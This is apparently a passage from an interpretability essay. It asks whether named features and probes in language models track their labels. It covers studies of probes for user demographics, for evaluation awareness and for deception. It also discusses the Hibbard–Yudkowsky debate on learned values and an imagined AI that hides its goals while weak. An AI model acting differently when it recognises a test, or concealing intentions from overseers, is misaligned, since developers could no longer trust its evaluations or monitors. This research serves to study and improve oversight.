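Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions for each attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They generated two answers to each question, pushing the activations towards one group for the first answer and towards another for the second, for example "female" and "male". GPT-4 judged which answer was better suited to one of the two groups. With the control probes' directions, it matched the answers correctly 93% to 100% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The reading probes were more accurate than the control probes, but with their directions GPT-4 was right only 80% to 93% of the time.

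Steering along these directions changes what the model writes, an effect that a word classifier cannot show. In one case, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after steering towards low socioeconomic status it claimed that no direct flights were available.

It is less clear that these directions represent the user. A direction that only made feminine topics more likely would also lead to answers about dresses, and GPT-4 would match those answers to a woman. When steered towards little schooling, the model explained supply and demand through a child's wish for an expensive toy, although many adults have little schooling. A better test would be to steer towards "female" and ask what the user's brother should wear. If the direction represents the user's gender, the advice for the brother should stay the same.

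The dashboard study gives some evidence of a link to the user. The probe classified one man as female, and the model kept suggesting dresses to him. The reading apparently matched how the model was treating him, which would make this a model error rather than a readout error. Chen and colleagues report seeing this several times but give no count. Other mistakes are harder to classify. A woman who asked for camping ideas was classified as a man with little schooling, as was another who mentioned that she didn't own any dresses. To tell whether these were readout errors, one would need to know whether the model's advice changed too.

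### Stereotyped interests

Much of the information about the user in Chen and colleagues' conversations came from stereotypes written in by the models that generated them. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) separated what users say about themselves from what their interests suggest. They built 14,000 conversations from templates and ran them through three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Only some users began by stating their age, gender, race or socioeconomic status. Each conversation then had six turns about foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits, some associated with a particular group and some neutral.

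The probes were trained only on the opening lines of conversations, such as one in which the user claims to be 16, with an extra class for openings that gave no information. They therefore couldn't have learned the stereotypes from their training examples. Even so, when users hadn't stated a race but had stereotypically Asian interests, the probe for Gemma 2 predicted "Asian" in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% when the interests were neutral. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 24.6% and zero.

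For at least some groups, the models themselves treat interests as signs of identity. The readout alone could be in error, since a direction learned from the word "Asian" might also respond to miso soup. But the probabilities the models gave to the groups' names shifted too, and so did some of their answers. When asked after one such conversation for a story about the user attending a festival from their own culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. Yet when users asked directly what their race was, the models almost never named the stereotyped group.

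Stating an identity didn't always prevent stereotyping. When white or non-binary users had interests associated with another group, Gemma's probe predicted the stereotyped group more often than the stated one. For gender, Gemma's answers to indirect questions also mentioned the stereotyped group more often.

In the later layers, the probes were 100% accurate on the opening lines, but during neutral conversations with users of unstated age, the probes for Llama and Gemma drifted towards "child". Steering the activations towards the group a user had stated largely overcame the stereotypes, but steering them towards "no information" generally didn't, and answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. The label "no information" fitted the opening lines perfectly, but steering in that direction evidently doesn't stop a model from inferring things about its user.

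### Probes for being tested

Developers test models before release, but the results will mislead them if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". They often look for it in a model's written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute on two of Anthropic's models. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned unprompted that it was being tested in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

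A probe for "being tested" could fill this gap. Researchers have usually trained such probes on benchmark questions and ordinary chat, which differ in format as well as purpose. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated format from purpose in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four sets of prompts. The table shows the share of prompts in each set that each probe classified as tests. The standard probe was trained on the first and third sets, and the paired probe on all four.

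| Prompts | Purpose | Format | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | Test | Casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Requests from chatbot users | Use | Casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' requests rewritten as benchmark questions | Use | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's output depended on format in all four sets. Devbunova had matched the lengths of the probe's training prompts, and rewriting the users' requests in formal academic language without changing their layout had almost no effect. The cue was therefore the layout of a benchmark question, such as a list of four options. The probe's high accuracy on benchmarks and chat was very weak evidence that "being tested" was the right name for what it detected.

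Devbunova then made the probe's name at least partly accurate by changing only the training examples. In the combined data, format no longer predicted the label, and the paired probe classified most of the rewritten requests correctly. This suggests that the standard probe's failure was a readout error. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) credit this paired design with recovering "a genuine context signal".

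The table supports a weaker claim, because the held-out prompts came from the same four sources as the training prompts and the paired probe may have learned to recognise the sources. The casual test prompts make this likely. Each is only the first line of an everyday dialogue, with little to show that it comes from a test. The probe classified every one as a test anyway, perhaps because of their style or because they were shorter than the other prompts. It classified none of the 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as tests, although researchers use both for testing. That may be unavoidable, since a harmful request in a benchmark can look exactly like one from a user.

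A stronger defence of the paired probe would test it on new sources, with a word classifier as the baseline. Homework would be a good source, because students who paste in multiple-choice questions are real users whose prompts look like benchmarks. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) partly does this. It builds its probe from 16 pairs of prompts that present the same task either as a user's request or as a test, matched for style, length and topic, and evaluates it on separate datasets. But the test versions can refer explicitly to a benchmark or test, so the probe's direction might track any mention of tests, including a student's questions about an exam.

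### What the models themselves treat as a test

Nayan and colleagues used Devbunova's four sets to check whether models' answers distinguish tests from ordinary use. The best open model they tried reached an AUROC of only 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.491, about chance, although a paired probe had separated the same four sets using its activations. Either the model doesn't use this information when it answers, or the probe was detecting the sources. Devbunova's results cover only this model. Larger models may depend less on format, as the title of *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) suggests.

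Nayan and colleagues also steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along a direction that separates test contexts from ordinary use. Pushing towards "evaluation" raised the model's compliance with HarmBench requests by 7.5 percentage points, and pushing towards "deployment" lowered it by the same amount. Random directions had no such effect, so this one matters to the model's behaviour. But when the researchers told 35 models that a grader would assess the response, average compliance fell by 4.8 points. If the direction represented the belief that someone is testing the model, pushing towards "evaluation" should probably have lowered compliance too.

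In all these studies, the labels come from the source or wording of the prompt, so they don't show whether the model recognised a particular prompt as a test. Donnelly and colleagues tried to find this out by training Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it believed it was being tested, and not to mention this in its reasoning. They first trained it on invented documents about a family of models that behave this way.

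When the prompt identified Qwen as one of these models, Qwen added the sign to 99.7% of its answers on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, but to only 5.0% on HarmBench and 14.8% on ordinary chat. When the prompt also announced an evaluation, the rate on HarmBench rose to 94.3%. So the idea of a test affects whether Qwen adds the sign, but without an announcement Qwen relies mainly on whether a prompt looks like an exam question. Part of this pattern may come from the training, which used benchmark answers with the sign and chat answers without it. Before the training, Qwen's reasoning mentioned the possibility of being tested in 14% of HarmBench cases.

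Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from earlier activations, using ten linear probes and two other families of methods. None predicted it reliably. They had built all of these methods on the original Qwen, so the methods may have failed because the training changed the activations. Training a new probe on some of the marked answers would help show whether the information is still easy to read from the activations.

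If a model's internal concept of being tested is based on exam layout, a probe that responds to exam layout may be measuring that concept correctly. The mismatch with what people mean by "being tested" would then be an error in the model rather than the probe.

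## The argument from image classifiers to value-laden features

Well before anyone named features inside language models, people worried that a learned concept might match a human word only on familiar examples. They first worried about this in an AI's motives, because some researchers hoped to make an AI benevolent by training it to recognise something good.

### A dispute about recognising happiness

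In *Super-intelligent Machines*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2001) proposed giving machines emotions to keep those far more intelligent than people from harming humans. He rejected fixed laws like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories because laws are ambiguous and a clever machine could look for loopholes. Designers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build this learned recognition into more intelligent machines as a value, so that human happiness would reinforce whatever behaviour produced it. Hibbard warned that a badly chosen value could be dangerous. For example, a machine that maximised average happiness might learn to kill unhappy people.

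Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the recogniser itself would go wrong. In a May 2003 message, which Hibbard (2003) quoted in an email reply, he argued that vast numbers of tiny mannequins would also satisfy a happiness detector trained by experts. His *Magical Categories* (2008) sets out the argument at length, with molecule-sized smiley faces in place of the mannequins.

In his example, an AI learns the word "smile" from three photographs of smiles and from other photographs of frowns, cats, a boat and a car. Much later, when it is far more capable, it encounters a molecular smiley face. A rule that counts this as a smile and a rule that doesn't would both fit every training photograph, so the photographs don't determine which rule the AI has learned. People who find it obvious whether the molecular face is a smile are drawing on what they want the word for. Someone sorting artworks, for example,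 would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, even though she is made of paint.

Hibbard (2006) had already answered this criticism by email, after reading it in a draft book chapter. He wrote that anyone able to build a superintelligent machine could also build a recogniser more accurate than any person, and that tiny pictures would not fool it. He also complained that the chapter compared his idea to the tank-spotting network of the legend, a method he had never proposed. Yudkowsky (2006) replied the next day that the problem affects learning from labelled examples in general. He wrote that a network the size of a galaxy would have given the same result on the tank photographs.

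Both replies claim too much. If Hibbard meant that the recogniser would be more accurate on ordinary faces, that doesn't show how it would classify smiley faces, and if he meant more accurate on every possible input, he assumed what he needed to show. Yudkowsky couldn't know that a much larger network would learn the same rule, because a network's design affects which rule it learns. But size alone is no reason to expect a network to learn the intended rule. If cloudy skies predict the label perfectly in training, a larger network can't improve its training accuracy by detecting tanks instead.

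Hibbard also pointed to a revised proposal from 2004, in which machines would keep relearning how to recognise people and their happiness, using the agreement of the people they currently recognised. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference from the original, but continual relearning is one, because it would supply labels for new kinds of input, and new labels have repaired many of the probes and classifiers described so far. However, the machine's current rule for recognising people would also determine whose agreement counts. If that rule already accepted mannequins as people, the machine would treat a mannequin's nod as confirmation that the rule was correct.

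In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) still wanted machines to learn human values statistically, but he now treated machines corrupting the source of their reward as a separate problem. To address it, he proposed judging outcomes at one time by the values of people at another, which would presumably remove the incentive to make people easier to please.

### Having a concept and being guided by it

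Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, agreed in a comment on the 2008 post that happy faces would be a bad goal, but he thought intelligence requires reliable abstractions. In his view, a superintelligent machine might therefore fill the world with happy faces because that was its goal, but not because it had confused them with happy people.

Yudkowsky replied that some distinctions don't help with prediction and matter only to someone with particular values, so a machine without those values might never draw them. Legg answered that other people's beliefs are also patterns in the world. For example, he knew from the story of Socrates' death that hemlock was poisonous, though he had never seen the plant.

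Legg's answer fits language models well, because they learn from text that people wrote. A model that has to predict how a newspaper or a judge will describe an act should do better if it represents something close to what they call harm. In 2024 a commenter under the same post argued that events had refuted it, because the simple words Yudkowsky had mocked now work. The commenter had asked a language model about molecular smiley faces and got the answer people would want. Another commenter objected that any AI trained to produce highly rated answers would give that answer, whatever its goals.

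These two comments are compatible because the first is about whether a model can distinguish smiley faces from happiness, and the second is about whether that distinction affects its behavior. Networks can represent information without relying on it, as last-layer retraining showed for bird features in networks trained on Waterbirds.

Yudkowsky's post also describes an AI that has learned exactly which human expressions count as smiles and whose goal is smiles. It could still lock people's faces into permanent smiles. The AI's concept matches its label, and the fault lies in the designers' choice of goal.

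Someone who judges a model's goals by a feature named "harm" therefore assumes that the model represents harm, that the feature corresponds to that representation, and that the representation influences what the model does. Correct answers to direct questions about harm are evidence for the first assumption, but little evidence for the other two.

### The argument in four premises

The classifier cases bear mainly on whether a feature reads what its name suggests. The argument from them to features inside language models has four premises:

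1. If a rule agrees with a label on a sample, several different rules remain possible.
2. The rule that a network learned from such a sample has often not been the intended one.
3. People name internal features largely because the features agree with the names on a sample.
4. The inputs that matter for judging a model's goals differ from that sample.

The conclusion is that a feature's name alone doesn't justify trusting the feature on those inputs. The name could still be right.

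Without the second premise, the argument would apply to all learning from experience. A classifier could conceivably swap "cat" and "dog" whenever one corner pixel changes colour, but that possibility is too remote to worry about. Past classifier failures make a mismatch a realistic possibility, and only the second premise depends on them.

High agreement on the sample may be only weak evidence that a feature tracks harm. Suppose a team, before looking at any examples, gives a feature a 40% chance of tracking harm, a 40% chance of tracking some cue that accompanies harm in the sample, and a 20% chance of tracking something unrelated. High agreement rules out only the unrelated property, so the chance that the feature tracks harm rises from 40% to 50%.

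Suppose the feature passes a further test that a feature for harm would pass 95% of the time. If the test separates harm from the cue, so that a feature for the cue would pass only 10% of the time, the chance that the feature tracks harm rises to 90%. If the test uses another collection in which the cue still usually accompanies harm, a feature for the cue might pass 80% of the time, and the chance rises only to 54%.

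### Counting the rules that fit

Yudkowsky supported the first premise by counting possible concepts. A 256-by-256-pixel black-and-white image can take 2^65,536 forms, and every way of dividing those forms into two groups is a possible concept.

The implication of the count is easier to see with a smaller image. If an image is two pixels by two and each pixel is black or white, there are 16 possible images and 65,536 ways to divide them into two groups. Labels for eight of the images leave 256 of those ways open. Half of the 256 put any given unlabelled image in one group, and half put it in the other. A learner that chose one of these 256 ways at random would therefore do no better than guessing on new images.

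Real networks do far better than chance on new images similar to their training data, so training clearly doesn't select rules at random. The 2024 commenter dismissed such counting arguments for this reason, and the criticism is fair when someone uses the count to predict how often networks fail. Yudkowsky himself wrote that success depends on which rules a learner is biased toward.

The premise requires only two rules that a network might plausibly learn. As the discussion of sparsity showed, a preference for rules that use few features excludes the corner-pixel rule, but not a rule that uses grass or hostile wording.

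### Published failures are a selected sample

The word "often" in the second premise is hard to defend with case reports, because researchers publish failures more readily than successes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 classifiers rely on a shortcut. If researchers publish 40% of these failures and 1% of the successes, the literature will contain 20 failures and about 10 successes. About two thirds of the published classifiers will rely on a shortcut, compared with 5% of all classifiers.

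Some studies of internal features avoid part of this problem by testing a long list chosen in advance. Few of the word trends in BERT's neurons held across all four collections, and few of the first-letter units in sparse autoencoders responded mostly to the right letter. But quick, automatic methods produced these matches, so the high failure rates may not apply to features that someone has named carefully.

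The second premise therefore supports only the claim that named features fail often enough to be worth checking, not a specific failure rate. Even a low rate matters when people rely on many names together. If each of 20 features has a 95% chance of being accurately named, and failures are independent, the chance that all 20 are accurately named is only 36%.

### What broader data separates

Language models learn from far broader data than most of the failed classifiers did, so cues that occur together in narrow data may appear separately in theirs. But people choose a feature's name using a different and usually much smaller sample, which can mislead them even if the model has a good concept of harm. Broadening the sample used for naming would test the objection better.

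Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested probes that detect deception in Google's Gemma 3 models. In the main dataset, a model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once when instructed to be honest and once when instructed to give a false answer. Kumar then trained linear probes to distinguish the two sets of answers using the activations at the last token. On held-out answers, the best probe for each of four model sizes had an AUROC of at least 0.998.

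Kumar then told the models to write in eight styles, including pirate, robot and poet. The average AUROC fell to between 0.49 and 0.76, depending on the model's size. For two of the models, he trained new probes on the original answers plus answers in four of the styles, and tested them on the other four: Shakespearean, childlike, slang and sarcastic. The table shows the averages on these four test styles for the largest model, which has 27 billion parameters.

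| Training of the probe | Layer | AUROC on the four new styles |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers only | 27 | 0.485 |
| Original answers only | 34 | 0.921 |
| Original answers and four other styles | 34 | 0.983 |

At layer 34, adding the styles raised the probe's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random deceptive answer above a random honest one, from 0.921 to 0.983. In a model with 4 billion parameters, the AUROC rose from 0.916 to 0.979. Sarcasm remained the hardest of the new styles, with an AUROC of about 0.93 in the larger model.

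The table doesn't support Kumar's conclusion that the larger model's collapse was entirely due to narrow training data. About seven eighths of the rise from 0.485 to 0.983 came with the change of layer, since a probe trained only on the original answers scored 0.921 at the new layer. Varied examples may have helped him choose that layer, because he repeated the selection for the second experiment.

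The added styles also left the instruction to lie in place as a cue. In 29% to 41% of the answers labelled deceptive, the model may have told the truth despite being told to lie. In the two models where Kumar checked this, the probes separated these answers from honest ones as well as they separated real lies. He acknowledges that the probes seem to detect the instruction to lie rather than the lie. They could still help detect that someone has told a model to deceive, but they might miss a model that lies without being told to. Adding more styles would not have separated the instruction from the lie, because every style came with the same two instructions.

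Probes trained on the original answers also transferred poorly to other kinds of deception. In the largest model, one such probe got 0.147, far below 0.5, on cases where the model's answer contradicted what it otherwise seemed to believe. This means it gave the honest answer the higher score in about 85% of pairs.

Broader data therefore helps with cues that vary independently of the label in that data. It can also introduce a new cue that correlates with the label. For example, Zech and colleagues pooled X-rays from two hospitals with very different pneumonia rates, which made the hospital a cue for pneumonia.

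Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, examined whether poor transfer is a readout error. They trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then tested it on two insider-trading datasets and one sandbagging dataset, in which a model deliberately performs badly. They also trained new probes on each of these three test datasets, using only the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most.

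| Test data | Probe trained on role-play | Probe trained on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Insider trading, confirmation | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The second column used cross-validation, so those probes scored only examples left out of their training. Their success shows that the activations contained the information, and that the original probe had combined the directions in a way that didn't generalize.

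Yoo and Skapars then had a language model read the examples at both extremes of each of the 100 directions, describe the direction and rate how widely it was likely to apply. Keeping only the 19 highest-rated directions raised the role-play probe's AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on the insider trading reports, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. The language model had seen no examples from the new datasets, so descriptions based on a sample can carry some information about how directions behave elsewhere. The evidence comes from one model and one training set, and they did not test whether that model uses these directions.

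### Evidence from steering

A defender of named features could reject the third premise, because researchers often have more evidence than a feature's agreement with its label. They also steer the model along the feature's direction and check whether its behaviour changes as the name predicts. This test can rule out a direction that matches the label on the sample but has no influence on the model. Most of the classifier cases lacked this kind of evidence about internal features.

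But a direction can pass a steering test and still be a poor measure of the concept. Suppose a model has perpendicular directions for harm and hostility, and refuses requests because of harm alone. A team's direction mixes the two, with weights of 0.8 on harm and 0.6 on hostility. Adding five units of it to the model's activations on a harmless request raises the harm component by 4, and the model refuses. The team takes this as confirmation that the direction represents harm.

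The team then uses the same direction to read requests. A calm request with 3 units of harm and no hostility gets a reading of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. An angry complaint with 4 units of hostility and no harm gets a reading of 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, so no threshold can separate the two. Steering can succeed if the direction contains enough of the concept, but an accurate reading also requires the direction to contain little else that varies between requests.

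Steering experiments also provide direct evidence only about the inputs they used. A direction that makes a model refuse short requests may have a different effect during a long task, when other parts of the network are active. Sometimes the effect contradicts the direction's name even on familiar inputs, as when steering a model towards "evaluation" made it comply with more harmful requests. Experimenters could reduce this uncertainty by steering on unfamiliar inputs, but they would first have to state what behaviour they would expect there if the name were accurate.

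### Features that nobody trained to match a name

Training rewards an image classifier for using any cue that predicts the label. But most internal features, including the units of a sparse autoencoder, are learned without a "harm" label, so training cannot push them towards cues that only correlate with that label. On this view, the analogy with classifiers holds for probes, which people train on labels, but not for most internal features.

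Training on labels can teach a network shortcuts, but it can also bring its internal concepts closer to the labels. The concept units of Koh and colleagues, which were trained this way, matched their labels better than probes on an ordinary network did. A feature that developed for some other purpose had no such training, and may correspond to no human word at all.

Searching for a feature to name creates a similar pressure toward shortcuts. Suppose five of 100,000 units respond to harm wherever it occurs, and 50 respond to cues that happened to accompany it in the sample. If all 55 fit the sample equally well, someone who picks one of them at random has a 91% chance of picking a shortcut, even though no unit was trained on the label. Searching more units makes it easier to find a good match on the sample, but it doesn't show which matches will hold outside it.

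Legg's point about hemlock is a better reason for optimism. If a concept helps to predict what people write, training on text rewards the model for representing it. This is plausible for harm in general, which people discuss constantly. It is less plausible for a concept that rarely affects the next word, or for the exact boundary in a particular company's rules.

### Inputs that reveal a model's goals

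The fourth premise is weak for some uses of named features. A company that monitors ordinary requests can collect new examples every week and retrain its probe when the traffic changes. Its sample will never cover every possible request, but most new requests will resemble earlier ones.

The premise is much stronger for questions about what a model would do with more power or less supervision. Yudkowsky's imagined AI behaves well while it is weak, because pleasing its programmers is the only way it can produce smiles. Its early behaviour contains no examples of what it would do once it could produce them by other means, so nobody can label such examples before it gains that ability. One commenter added that such an AI, if it understood its situation, might avoid disturbing behaviour to reassure its programmers. In that case, even a large sample of early behaviour would mislead them.

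Researchers can partly fill this gap with artificial scenarios in which a model appears to have an opportunity to misbehave. But these scenarios contain cues of their own, and the format controls on probes for "being tested" showed that a probe's reading can depend strongly on layout. A feature that matches its label in fifty invented scenarios may still be responding to something that all invented scenarios share.

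### Cases without a known answer

Researchers could confirm the classifiers' failures because they knew the right answers. But there may be no right answer about what counts as harm in the cases where people most want to consult a "harm" feature.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with Terri Schiavo, an American woman whose family fought in court over whether to end her life support after severe brain damage. However well an AI trained on pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece learned the distinction, the pictures couldn't settle whether ending her life support was murder. Nobody in ancient Greece had to weigh the considerations her case raised, so those considerations didn't influence the labels.

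This weakens the analogy by making a mismatch harder to detect and sometimes harder to define, though no less likely. For some hard cases, an error rate may not make sense until people decide what they want the word to cover.

Researchers can learn from disagreement between probes even without knowing the right answers. Suppose two probes agree with the label "harm" on the original sample but give opposite answers on 30% of new requests. If each request has a right answer, one of the probes is wrong every time they disagree, so their average error rate on the new requests is at least 15%. If some of the requests have no right answer, the disagreement shows that the original sample didn't determine what "harm" means for them. Agreement is less informative because both probes may rely on the same shortcut.

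### Four predictions

If the argument is right, a feature's score on held-out examples from the naming sample should reveal little about its score elsewhere. The studies of harm and deception support this, because in them a high score on held-out examples was compatible with almost any result under shift. Wang and colleagues' probes did almost perfectly on held-out requests but missed most of HarmBench. Kumar's four probes were almost equally good on held-out answers but ranged from chance to moderately good on answers in new styles. Smith and colleagues' probe for harm scored almost perfectly on both old and new data.

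The argument also predicts that a failing probe will track whatever accompanied the label in the sample. Experimenters can check this by changing one property at a time. The standard probe for "being tested" tracked the layout of benchmark questions. Kumar's probes responded to the instruction to lie even when the answer was true. The evidence about harm is less clear, because replacing a request's harmful content changes its vocabulary as well as its meaning.

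Adding examples that break the link between a cue and the label should repair the failures due to that cue and leave others in place. The first half of this prediction is supported for writing style, prompt format and input length, but the second half has less support. Kumar's added styles couldn't separate the instruction from the lie, but he doesn't report whether the probes trained with them became better or worse at detecting other kinds of deception. Until someone tests repaired probes for several cues at once, we can't rule out that some repairs help more broadly than predicted.

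Yudkowsky's version also implies that names for values will fail more often than names for plainer properties. He thought that the boundaries of words like "good" depend on so many human concerns that no set of examples could convey them. The reported studies neither support nor refute this. Names failed badly for the first letters of words, which are exactly defined and unrelated to values, while a probe for harm carried over almost perfectly to mostly clear-cut requests. A fair comparison would take a value-laden concept and a plain one from the same model, choose both names from equally large and varied samples, and test them under equally large shifts. The hard part would be finding unfamiliar cases of harm on which careful people still agree.
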